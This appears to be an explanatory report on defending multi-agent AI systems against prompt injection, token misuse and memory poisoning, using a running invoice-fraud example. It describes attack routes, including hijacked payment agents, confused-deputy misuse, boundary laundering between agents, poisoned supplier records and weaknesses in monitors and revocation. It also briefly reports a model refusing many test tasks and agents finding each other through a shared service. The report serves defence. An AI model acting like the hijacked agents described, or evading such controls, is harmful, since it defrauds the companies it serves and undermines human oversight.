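| Coordinator | time before 10:10 | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "time before 10:10") |

The coordinator holds s₁, so it can compute the three signatures below it. The payer receives the text and s₄. When the payer requests a payment, the service recomputes the series from its secret and checks that the result is s₄. It then checks the request against every restriction.

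Suppose an attacker hijacks the payer. Several attacks now fail:

- Paying supplier 207, paying supplier 114 $18,400 or paying anyone at 10:11 breaks a restriction.
- Deleting the $2,000 limit breaks the signature. The shortened token would need HMAC(s₂, "time before 10:10"), and the payer can't recover s₂ from s₄.
- Adding "amount ≤ $40,000" produces a valid token but gains nothing. Every restriction must hold, so the limit is still $2,000.
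- Making a new token requires the service's secret.

All this depends on the payer never seeing s₁. If the coordinator's own token ends up in a shared log, any agent that reads the log can use the wider authority.

A wrong $2,000 payment to supplier 114 still succeeds. The supplier may have sent the same invoice twice, or a criminal may have put a false account number in the supplier file. Either way, the request names the permitted supplier, is for a permitted amount, and arrives in time. The original invoice fraud would also have passed, because the coordinator would have issued a token that matched the fraudulent invoice.

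The $2,000 limit also doesn't stop repeated requests, because it applies to each one separately. A hijacked payer that sent one request per second could move $1.2 million in ten minutes. Signatures alone can't prevent this, so the service has to accept each token only once or keep a running total of payments.

When an agent delegates a budget, it must also pass on the running total of what has been spent. Suppose the coordinator has a budget of $50,000 and has spent $45,000. If the payer inherits the $50,000 limit but starts its count at zero, it can spend ten times what the coordinator has left. Muruaga proves that an agent's authority cannot grow from one delegation to the next if software outside the model gives each agent only the permissions that both its parent and its role allow, and if each agent inherits the amount its parent has already spent.

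Macaroons can also require proof from a third party. The coordinator could add a restriction that the payer must present fresh proof of the checker's approval. The hijacked payer then couldn't pay by itself, though a deceived checker would still supply the proof.

Macaroons have practical drawbacks. They are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies the payer's macaroon gets the payer's limited authority, unless a restriction ties it to one machine or key. Only the service that holds the secret can verify a standard macaroon, but Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without this limit. López-Alt (2013) began the formal study of the cryptography. Madden (2024) describes how to use macaroons as OAuth tokens but cites the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid them. Macaroons have attracted new interest for agents, and *AIP* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind proposal for delegation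 tokens based on macaroons.

South recommends macaroons and Biscuit, a similar format, for networks without a central server. But if agents can delegate without telling the company, it may not know which agents hold authority. For the invoice team, a central server that prevents agents from widening authority is probably simpler.

### What popular frameworks leave out

Developers can build these protections today, but agent frameworks don't include them by default. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four threats:

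- Confused deputy: injected text makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker.
- Token theft: an attacker copies a credential and uses it elsewhere.
- Privilege escalation: injected text makes an agent acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- Compromised sub-agent: a hijacked sub-agent can do more than its part of the task requires, because its parent passed on too much authority.

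They derive eight requirements from these. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, met none of them by default. The Model Context Protocol, whose optional authorisation rules build on OAuth, did better.

| Requirement | Met by MCP's authorisation rules |
|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
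| Credentials work only for their intended holder | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | Partly |
| A complete log reveals tampering | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

All three frameworks were vulnerable to all four threats. MCP partially protected against token theft, because each of its tokens works only with a particular server, but it didn't protect against the other three threats.

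For these results, Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. The MCP marks involve judgement, and a second table in the paper rates the same specification differently on key changes, revocation and logging. The result for the three frameworks is more certain, since none of them claims to be an authorisation system. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, also found that LangGraph doesn't check each call's permissions by default.

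Real deployments may fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40 percent offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### A broker between the agents and their tools

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues every token and checks every tool call. When one agent delegates to another, the broker makes a new token that has narrower permissions, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Much like macaroons, the tokens are signed with HMAC, but agents have to ask the broker for each new one. Before a tool runs, the broker checks the token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status. It then logs the delegation chain.

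The broker blocked all four threats in the researchers' tests, along with 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token. It accepted none of the 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a bearer token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

These numbers show that the broker enforces its rules, but they say less about how much safer a company would be:

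- The 8,100 is the size of a synthetic environment, and the 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers delegated within it. The broker let the sub-agent do its task and nothing else. In a real company, somebody has to define each task that narrowly without preventing legitimate work. Dantuluri and Sundi themselves put less weight on the ratio than on the fact that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the environment.
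- The forged tokens were random or altered. With a 128-bit signature, a size that Birgisson and colleagues suggest, an attacker would have to guess one value out of about 3 × 10³⁸. The zero is therefore a useful check for programming errors, but any correct HMAC system would achieve it.
- The time is for calculations on a laptop. A separate broker would add a network round trip, though this would usually still be short compared with the model's own response time.
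- No live model took part, so the tests couldn't show how many legitimate tasks a real agent would fail to finish under the broker's limits.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The results come from the small broker, which they have not released, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

The broker blocks a confused deputy attack only when the requested action falls outside the delegated scope. A confused deputy misuses authority it really has, and the broker doesn't check whether an action within that scope is justified. It would refuse an attacker's payment to supplier 207, which is outside the scope, but approve an undeserved $2,000 payment to supplier 114, which is within it.

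### Misuse within the limits

Muruaga measured how much harm an agent could do without exceeding its permissions. The tests used InjecAgent, a collection of prompt-injection attacks on agents with tools, and assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker. Muruaga's system narrows authority at each delegation and forbids certain combinations of actions. For instance, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, but not both in one session.

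The system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules, 39.9 percent of the attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4 percent succeeded even under the full rules, because each needed only a single action that the agent was allowed to take.

Further checks can stop some of these. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that examines where the important details of a request came from. For a payment, the recipient's name must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions. If the name appears only in an email or document the agent has read, the system refuses the payment. It also issues payment tokens that last 30 seconds and work once, which prevents the repeated payments described above.

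They tested it with live models on InjecAgent and on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and test | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |

Some of the remaining successful attacks only needed the agent to write something misleading, and others exploited details that the policy's author had not marked as sensitive. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, so attacks could still succeed in conditions where they recorded zero successes.

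This kind of check could have stopped the invoice fraud when the coordinator changed the bank account, because the new number came only from an outsider's email. The system would have needed to keep the number labeled with that source through the reader's summary. After the change, the number would be in the supplier file, which a company would naturally treat as trusted. Suresh and Gao do not track sources through long-term memory, which they leave to future work.

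Both systems also block some legitimate work. When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the AgentDojo task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Muruaga's system lowered the rate by 13.9 points in AgentDojo runs that contained attacks, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

### When trust changes but permission stays the same

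A token issued at 10:00 reflects what the company knew then. If the payer reads a malicious document at 10:02, it becomes less trustworthy but keeps the same permissions. *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agent security, attributes many attacks to this mismatch. It finds that most defences try to protect an agent's beliefs or plans, and that few adjust its permissions.

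Under one proposal, a system allows an action only if trust divided by risk exceeds a threshold. Trust combines the reliability of the agent's information with that of its plan, and risk reflects how sensitive, irreversible and far-reaching the action is. In one example, an agent reads hidden text in a web advertisement instructing it to transfer money. The information scores 0.09 because it comes from an unverified page, the plan scores 0.3 and the risk scores 1. Trust divided by risk is therefore 0.09 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.027, below the threshold of 1.5, so the system asks the user to confirm.

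The example doesn't show that the trust scores can tell good transfers from bad ones. The researchers chose the scores by hand, and every score lies between 0 and 1. With a risk of 1, the result can never exceed 1, so even a transfer that the user had personally requested would fall below 1.5. In effect, a person must confirm every high-risk transfer, which may be a sensible rule.

Suresh and Gao built a simpler version that reacts to behaviour. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A refused request or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal result raises it slightly. After two anomalies the agent loses permission to change anything, and after three the system isolates it.

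This would catch an attacker who keeps testing the limits, but it would have missed the invoice fraud if the company's rules had allowed every step, because no score would have fallen. It could also penalise an honest agent. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one mistaken refusal would bar a new agent from paying until it had produced 79 normal results. If the agent retried the payment twice in the meantime, the system would count those refusals as anomalies and isolate it.

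### Taking authority back

Lowering trust in an agent helps only if the company can also cancel the authority the agent has passed on. Suppose someone discovers at 10:04 that an attacker controls the coordinator, and cancels the coordinator's token. The payer still holds a token derived from that one, and it is valid until 10:10.

Under Token Exchange, the payer's token may keep working for those six minutes. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and Jones and colleagues let implementers decide whether revoking one affects the other. A transaction token may even outlast the token exchanged for it, if the issuing service's policy allows.

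With macaroons, the payment service can disable the coordinator's token and every token derived from it by refusing identifier A71. Cancelling only the payer's token is harder, because the coordinator made it without telling the service. The coordinator can prepare for this by adding a restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service with each payment. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest tokens that last only seconds, which would rarely need to be revoked.

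Each time the payer uses its token, AgentCap's gateway traces the chain back to the original grant, checking that each token has a valid signature, only narrows the authority passed to it and has not been revoked. Checking a chain of three delegations took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker likewise rejects any token whose parent has been revoked. In either system, revoking the coordinator's token at 10:04 would stop the payer's next request.

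The check works only if the gateway has an up-to-date record of revocations. Keeping that record current is easier within one company than between several. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run systems to future work. Revoking the coordinator's token also stops every legitimate payment that depends on it, so staff have to find out which invoices are still unpaid. If the bank sent a fraudulent payment at 10:03, the company has to recover the money by other means.

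## How can messages, shared memory and group decisions be protected?

Narrow permissions help little when the information behind a permitted action is false. In the invoice fraud, the coordinator was allowed to update the supplier file and the checker to approve an invoice that matched it. The company therefore also has to protect the messages between its agents, the information they store, how they reach joint decisions, and the log that people will rely on afterwards.

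### Signing a message

The dishonest supplier who broke into the software that carries the messages swapped the invoice numbers on two verdicts. A digital signature over each complete verdict would have exposed the swap. HumanAssisted's *JACS* describes the JSON Agent Communication Standard, an open-source system for such signatures. A March 2026 filing presented the system to NIST, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

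When the checker approves an invoice, its software writes the verdict as a structured document with an ID, a version and a date. It puts the document into a standard form and signs it, much as A2A publishers sign agent cards. It also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Unlike TLS protection, the signature stays with the document, so the payer can check it after any number of proxies have handled it, and an auditor can check it a year later.

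The signature has to tie the verdict to one task. If the checker signed only the word "approved", the supplier could attach that signed approval to any invoice. The signed text should include the invoice number, the amount, the account and the intended recipient. JACS lists the fields that each signature covers, and the payer's software should confirm that the list includes every field it relies on.

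A signature doesn't stop an attacker from sending a genuine approval twice. As with DPoP, the sender can prevent such a replay by including the time and a nonce, a value used only once. The code of *jacs 0.9.5* sets a default window of 300 seconds and stores the nonces received during that window. It rejects a copy that arrives after six minutes because it is too old, and one that arrives after two minutes because its nonce is already stored. Sharif's Internet-Draft *MCPS* proposes the same combination for MCP messages.

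If the list of nonces exists only in the payer's working memory, a restart erases it, and two copies of the payer with separate lists would each accept the message once. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposed protocol for agent messages, requires a record that survives restarts and that all copies of the recipient share. Some approvals have to wait longer than five minutes, for instance until a person signs for a large payment. The payer's software can check freshness when the approval arrives and give the approval a later expiry time.

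### A signed message can still be false

A valid signature shows who sent a text but doesn't prove that the text is true, as HumanAssisted acknowledges, or that it is harmless. For example, the reader's misleading summary would also have carried a valid signature.

Ghosh's protocol partly closes this gap by requiring agents to attach evidence to their claims. A separate service, which the agent can't control, holds the signing keys and logs the agent's tool calls. If the agent claims that a person approved a refund, for example, it must attach the supporting records. The recipient's software checks those records and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. The software can mark a claim as proven only if at least one record comes from a source other than the agent.

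The evidence also has to show what the person approved. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so a dishonest agent could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", ask Alice to approve it, and then claim she had approved the refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted such false claims. The current version requires three linked records: Alice's approval, the request she answered, and the action she was asked to approve. The recipient can also require the approved action to match the one now requested.

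Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained or relied on something false. A recipient using plain A2A accepted all 712 because A2A does not check such claims. With the new protocol, the recipient accepted 10, rejected 626 and flagged 76 as unproven. A company would lose some of that protection if its agents acted on unproven claims. All 10 accepted messages cited tests that had passed but then failed after someone changed the code. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so attacks that the benchmark does not include might succeed more often.

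In the invoice fraud, the claim that the accounts department had confirmed the new number would have been unproven, because no such approval existed. The fraud would have failed if the coordinator's software had required a proven approval before changing a bank account. But the protocol cannot establish that an invoice is genuine, because it covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a particular internet host, or that the agent wrote a particular file.

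### How a poisoned memory outlives the attack

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into something that agents will read later. The criminal's email affected one conversation, but the account number in the supplier file affects every later invoice from that supplier. The number stays in the file after the company deletes the email, replaces the reader's model and revokes every token, and nothing about it shows that it came from a stranger.

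The entry can also lead to others. The coordinator might write a note that the supplier changed banks in June, a monthly summary might repeat the note, and a newly created agent might inherit the summary. Deleting the original account number does not remove the note, the summary or the new agent's copy.

Restricting write permissions is the simplest defence. The coordinator can currently edit the whole supplier file. The company could let it update delivery notes and contact names but allow only a finance employee to change an account number. The files that shape an agent's behaviour need similar protection. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, attacks spread most readily when stored in the file that loads with an agent's instructions, so software outside the model should make that file read-only.

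Agents need to write some memories, however, or they can't learn from their work. Provenance labels help protect those entries. The label on the new account number might show that the coordinator wrote it from the reader's summary, which was based on an email from outside the company. The scaffolding should write the label, because a model might leave something out, as the reader did. Software can then keep entries from outside sources away from payment decisions.

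Quarantine prevents other agents from using a suspicious or important entry until someone has checked it. For example, a supplier's new bank account number could be quarantined until an employee calls the supplier on the phone number already on file, not the one in the email. This is practical for bank accounts because they rarely change. If employees also had to approve every delivery note, they would probably start approving them without reading them.

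### Undoing the damage

Suppose the coordinator stores the false account number on 3 June and the company discovers it on 3 July. Restoring the supplier file from the 2 June backup removes the number, but it also removes a month of legitimate changes. It doesn't correct the notes and summaries that agents wrote elsewhere.

With good provenance labels, software can list everything derived from the bad entry, such as two approvals, a payment, three notes and a monthly summary. The company can then delete the notes, cancel the approvals and regenerate the summary from the remaining entries. This works only if the labels record what each agent had read when it wrote something. An agent that read the false number may have used it in a later note without mentioning it, so the software has to list that note as possibly affected.

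The search also has to cover copies. Cai and colleagues found child agents working from outdated copies of their parents' memory. Such an agent could write the false number back into the repaired file. A rollback cannot reverse the payment. Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main unsolved challenges in defending multi-agent systems.

### Labels that control actions

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every calculation, and uses them to decide which actions to allow. Microsoft researchers describe one version, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

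An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that combines them. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy, such as a rule that only trusted data may determine who gets paid.

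Once a language model has read an untrusted email, nobody can tell which parts of its later output the email influenced, so the software has to treat all of that output as untrusted. The agent could then do almost nothing important. FIDES avoids this by putting the untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also ask a second model with no tools to read the text and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

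CaMeL, a related design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the agent plan before it sees any untrusted data. One model turns the user's request into a complete program, and a second model without tools handles the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the policies. Because the program is written before any untrusted data is read, a malicious email can supply values to it but can't add steps.

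For the invoice team, the program might read the email, extract the account number and update the supplier file if the number has changed. The criminal doesn't need to add a harmful step, because the program already updates the file. The company also needs a policy that blocks any update with an untrusted account number until an employee confirms the number.

Labels wouldn't stop every leak either. In the earlier example, an employee worked out a confidential unit price by dividing a payment by the number of boxes. The employee was allowed to read both figures, so the standard rule would also allow them to read the result.

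### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so the result shows how FIDES performs with correct labels. A company would have to work out those labels itself.

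The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, as this table of GPT-4o results without attacks shows.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables allowed some tasks to be completed that policies alone would have blocked, except for travel tasks, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the FIDES result on travel tasks rose to 68 percent.

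CaMeL is also secure, but it can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished and require more processing. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun, using an adapted version of the released code, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper introduces, completed 59. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. A version of FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

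In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) build on CaMeL and try to make its tracking more reliable. They point out that CaMeL's interpreter can miss information revealed by what a program doesn't do. Suppose a program changes a "public" variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its value and its "public" label, but anyone who sees it can infer that the balance is high. The researchers designed a small programming language for agents that closes this gap. They used computer-checked proofs to show that secret or untrusted data can't influence what an observer sees, unless the program explicitly overrides a label or the data affects whether the program finishes.

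Across three models, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist, because the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use. Both failures were among the 423 runs of the harder combinations. The agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, which completed 18 of 48 runs.

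Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. To do the task, the agent had to override the "untrusted" label. When the researchers prevented it from doing so, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete legitimate tasks of this kind either. An invoice team faces this problem every day, because its job is to make payments based on documents from outsiders.

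### How labels get lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap where they interact. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A record in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

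The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the record as data, so their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The reader in the invoice team did much the same when it passed on a stranger's claim as its own report.

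Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and variables. The receiving agent's planning model can't read the variables. The interpreter blocks a request if its instructions depend on any tool's output. The variables keep their labels when sent, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies.

The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successes without CaMeL came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show whether multi-CaMeL would protect it from stronger attacks. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed by four of the models.

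| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

The result for Fable 5 covers only 45 tasks because the model refused the other 52, perhaps after detecting a security test. Most failures under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL occurred because an agent had to settle its plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step later. Stronger models lost less performance, probably because their plans covered more of what might happen.

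Multi-CaMeL is designed for a hierarchy in which each agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and networks of peers to future work, so the supplier file would need its own labels. They also ran their tests without data policies, and stopping the invoice fraud would require one. Still, the approach suits the invoice team better than most teams, because paying an invoice follows the same few steps each time. A company could use fixed plans for payments and account changes and give its agents more freedom in other tasks.

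### When five checkers are worth little more than one

A company might add more checkers and let them vote. If a trusted program collects every vote, a majority vote among 2f + 1 checkers can tolerate f dishonest or broken ones, so five checkers can tolerate two. Without such a program, a bad checker can send "approve" to one checker and "reject" to another. Byzantine fault tolerance then requires at least 3f + 1 checkers, so five can tolerate only one bad checker.

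These protocols ensure that the honest participants reach the same decision, but not that the decision is right. They offer no protection if one email deceives more than f participants at once.

Suppose each of five honest checkers has a 0.1 probability of being fooled by a fraudulent invoice, and a trusted program counts the votes. If they fail independently, the probability that at least three are fooled is

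10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86 percent. If any invoice that fools one checker fools all of them, the majority is fooled 10 percent of the time, exactly as often as a single checker. If half of cases are of each kind, the figure is the average, 5.4 percent. Even a thousand checkers couldn't bring it below 5 percent.

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and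 architectures differed. The study used exam-style questions and a hiring task, so the 60 percent figure can't be used in the calculation above. But it suggests that checkers bought from different vendors won't make independent errors.

The company can measure for itself how often its checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose it sends 100 deceptive invoices to two checkers and each approves 10. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same invoice only about once. If they approve eight of the same invoices, the second checker adds little, because it catches only two of the 10 that the first missed.

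Giving checkers different evidence can matter more than using different models. Five checkers that read the same summary and the same supplier file would all have approved the criminal's invoice, because the summary matched the file. It would be better to give one checker the original email and another the supplier's past invoices, and to have a person phone the supplier. Each should record a verdict before seeing the others' verdicts, so that one persuasive mistake can't spread. Yang and colleagues warn that compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless, so even separate verdicts may not be independent.

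Signatures can protect a group's vote. In JACS, several agents can sign the same document, and the agreement takes effect once enough of them have signed, for example two out of three. According to HumanAssisted's *Security Model*, a hash locks the content so that nobody can swap the document after the first agent has signed. The signatures show who agreed to what, but the signers could all run on the same model and share its mistakes.

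### What a tamper-evident log can prove

A hash-chained log can reveal whether someone changed it after a fraud. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If an employee alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and anyone who checks the chain can see that something changed.

However, an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash and produce a chain that looks valid, so the company has to give someone else a recent hash. If it sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, the only entries the attacker can rewrite undetected are those made since the last hash was sent.

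Ghosh's protocol uses a Merkle tree, which is also used in the public logs of website certificates. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, so the company can show an auditor the disputed approval without revealing the other entries. An outside witness can also sign each new version of the log after checking that it extends the earlier versions. This exposes an operator who shows different histories to different people.

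In the invoice fraud, such a log could prove that nobody had altered the recorded sequence since the last outside check. An employee trying to protect whoever had configured the coordinator couldn't delete the record of its change without being detected.

The log can't prove that an entry was true when an agent wrote it. An Internet-Draft by Wang on signed event logs likewise describes its records as "verifiable event claims rather than global fact determination". A log also can't reveal an event the software never recorded, as with the altered file in Google's Dialogflow CX. An investigator needs the full log, because an agent that chooses which entries to present can show a genuine approval and leave out the later cancellation.

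Before anything goes wrong, the company also has to decide what to log. The invoice team's log listed only the coordinator as the source of the new account number, and a hash chain would have preserved that incomplete record. Provenance labels would have let the investigator trace the number back to the criminal's email.

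## How are the defences combined in a production system?

Each protection described so far covers only part of an attack's route. Signed verdicts would have exposed the swapped invoice numbers but not the false bank account, and a narrow payment token limits the payer but not the coordinator. Companies therefore layer their defences, so an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. Suppose the invoice team already has separate identities, narrow tokens and labels that record where data came from. The remaining layers are in the software around the agents.

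### Isolation and network access

Each agent runs in its own sandbox, with its own files, memory and keys. If an attacker gets the reader agent to run malicious code, that code can't copy the payer's keys or rewrite the checker's instructions. Dialogflow CX lacked this separation, so someone who could edit one chatbot could interfere with others in the same project. Isolation uses more computing power and makes agents slower to start, and agents that used to share a folder have to send each other what they need.

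Microsoft gives each session of its hosted agents a separate sandbox, which shuts down when idle and later resumes with its files. Shutting down saves money, but restoring the files also restores anything an attacker wrote to them, which is another reason to make an agent's instruction files read-only.

A sandbox also needs limits on its network connections. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes an invoice agent that looks up vendors and checks payment records. It needs two web addresses, so the policy allows only those two. If a document contains a link to an unfamiliar upload site, the connection fails even if the model tries to follow it. A check inside one of the agent's tools would be weaker, because a helper library could connect without using that tool. Imam first runs the policy in audit mode, then enforces it and tests both a permitted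 address and a forbidden one.

This layer stops a hijacked agent from sending data to the attacker's server or downloading the attacker's code. It can't stop misuse of a permitted address, such as the bank's, which the payer has to reach. Somebody also has to maintain the list, or payments will fail when the bank changes its address. The list should cover internal services too, since the agents in OpenAI's evaluation found each other through a package service that all their sandboxes could reach.

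### A gateway in front of every tool

When the payer's model generates a request to send £1,840, its scaffolding passes the request to a gateway. The gateway checks the payer's identity and token, compares the request with the company's rules and records its decision before sending any payment to the bank. Security engineers call such a gateway a policy enforcement point, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. In its guidance on tool access, Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires and recording the reasons for every decision.

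The gateway is useful only if the payer can't bypass it, so it should hold the bank credentials itself. The network policy should let the payer reach the gateway but not the bank.

Checking credentials is a different job from deciding whether the business permits an action. *The Model Isn't the Boss* (Binko, 2026) assigns these jobs to separate software in an illustrative design for housing repairs, where a model may help prepare a payment instruction but never authorises one. In the invoice fraud, every credential was valid, so a gateway that checked only credentials would have released the money. A rule requiring an employee to confirm each new bank account would have stopped the fraud earlier, if edits to the supplier file also went through the gateway.

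Somebody who knows the business has to write these rules and keep them current. A mistaken rule blocks genuine payments, and if the gateway fails, the company can't pay anyone.

### Keeping untrusted text away from agents that act

The invoice team already separates the agent that reads emails from the agent that pays, but the criminal's claim still reached the paying agent through the reader's summary. In a stricter design, the reader may return only a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and an account number, and software rejects anything else. An account field that accepts only eight digits can't contain "accounts department has confirmed", but it can contain a false account number, so the gateway still needs its rule about new accounts.

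Using only four fields loses information. If a genuine supplier asks the company to deduct £200 for damaged boxes, no field can hold the request, so the reader has to send the email to a person.

### Limits on spending and new agents

The gateway can keep the running total that stops a hijacked payment agent from making many small payments. It should add up payments by supplier, regardless of which agent requests them.

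Agents can also waste computing power. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, built a test system on Microsoft's platform whose gateway limited each agent to 10,000 tokens (fragments of text, not credentials) a minute and each task to 25,000 an hour. The agent's own software supplied the task's ID, so an attacker who controlled that software could have invented new IDs and received a new hourly allowance with each one. The per-minute limit would still have applied because it depended on the agent's verified identity.

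A model may also choose how many agents there are. OpenAI offers a beta feature that lets a model create sub-agents and run them in parallel. If every agent can create three others, after four generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. At 25,000 tokens each, they could use about 3 million tokens. The company should therefore cap the total number of agents and make them share one budget. This also limits Sybil attacks. However, these limits may stop honest work at the end of the month, when the team has the most invoices and needs the most checkers.

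### Monitoring and stopping an agent

Monitoring can catch a combination of steps that each look normal, such as a new bank account followed two weeks later by a large payment to it. Microsoft recommends recording every agent's actions with common identifiers so that such steps can be connected. For the invoice team, every record about an invoice would carry the same identifier, from the supplier's email to the bank transfer.

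Microsoft warns that these records copy prompts, confidential knowledge and the results of tool calls, so someone who steals the log may not need to attack the agents. Binko recommends logging references to personal data instead of the data itself. Investigators will sometimes need the original email, however, so the company should keep it in a separate store that few people can open.

Once someone notices an attack, stopping the agent can take longer than expected. Wiggers removed an agent's permission to read a set of files and tried a read every ten seconds. Six reads succeeded before access ended after 60 seconds. Microsoft's documentation warns that permission changes can take up to ten minutes to take effect. A hijacked payment agent that sent one payment a second could make 60 payments during a 60-second delay and 600 during a ten-minute delay.

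The test system therefore also had a kill list, which the gateway checked on every call to the model. This stops an agent from planning another step, but a tool call it has already sent may still go through. For the invoice team, the gateway in front of the tools should check the list as well.

### When should a person approve?

The company requires a signature for payments above £20,000, and the criminal's invoice was for £18,400. With a £10,000 limit, a person would have reviewed that invoice, but they would also have had to review many more routine payments.

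People who approve requests all day stop reading them. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) describes users who consider a prompt carefully on Monday but approve it by reflex by Wednesday, because they have to make the same decision fifty times a day. Darinor, a security firm, recommends reserving human review for actions with a large blast radius, meaning those that would let an attacker reach many further actions, and enforcing limits on the rest in code. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the problem of scale, since companies expect to deploy thousands of agents.

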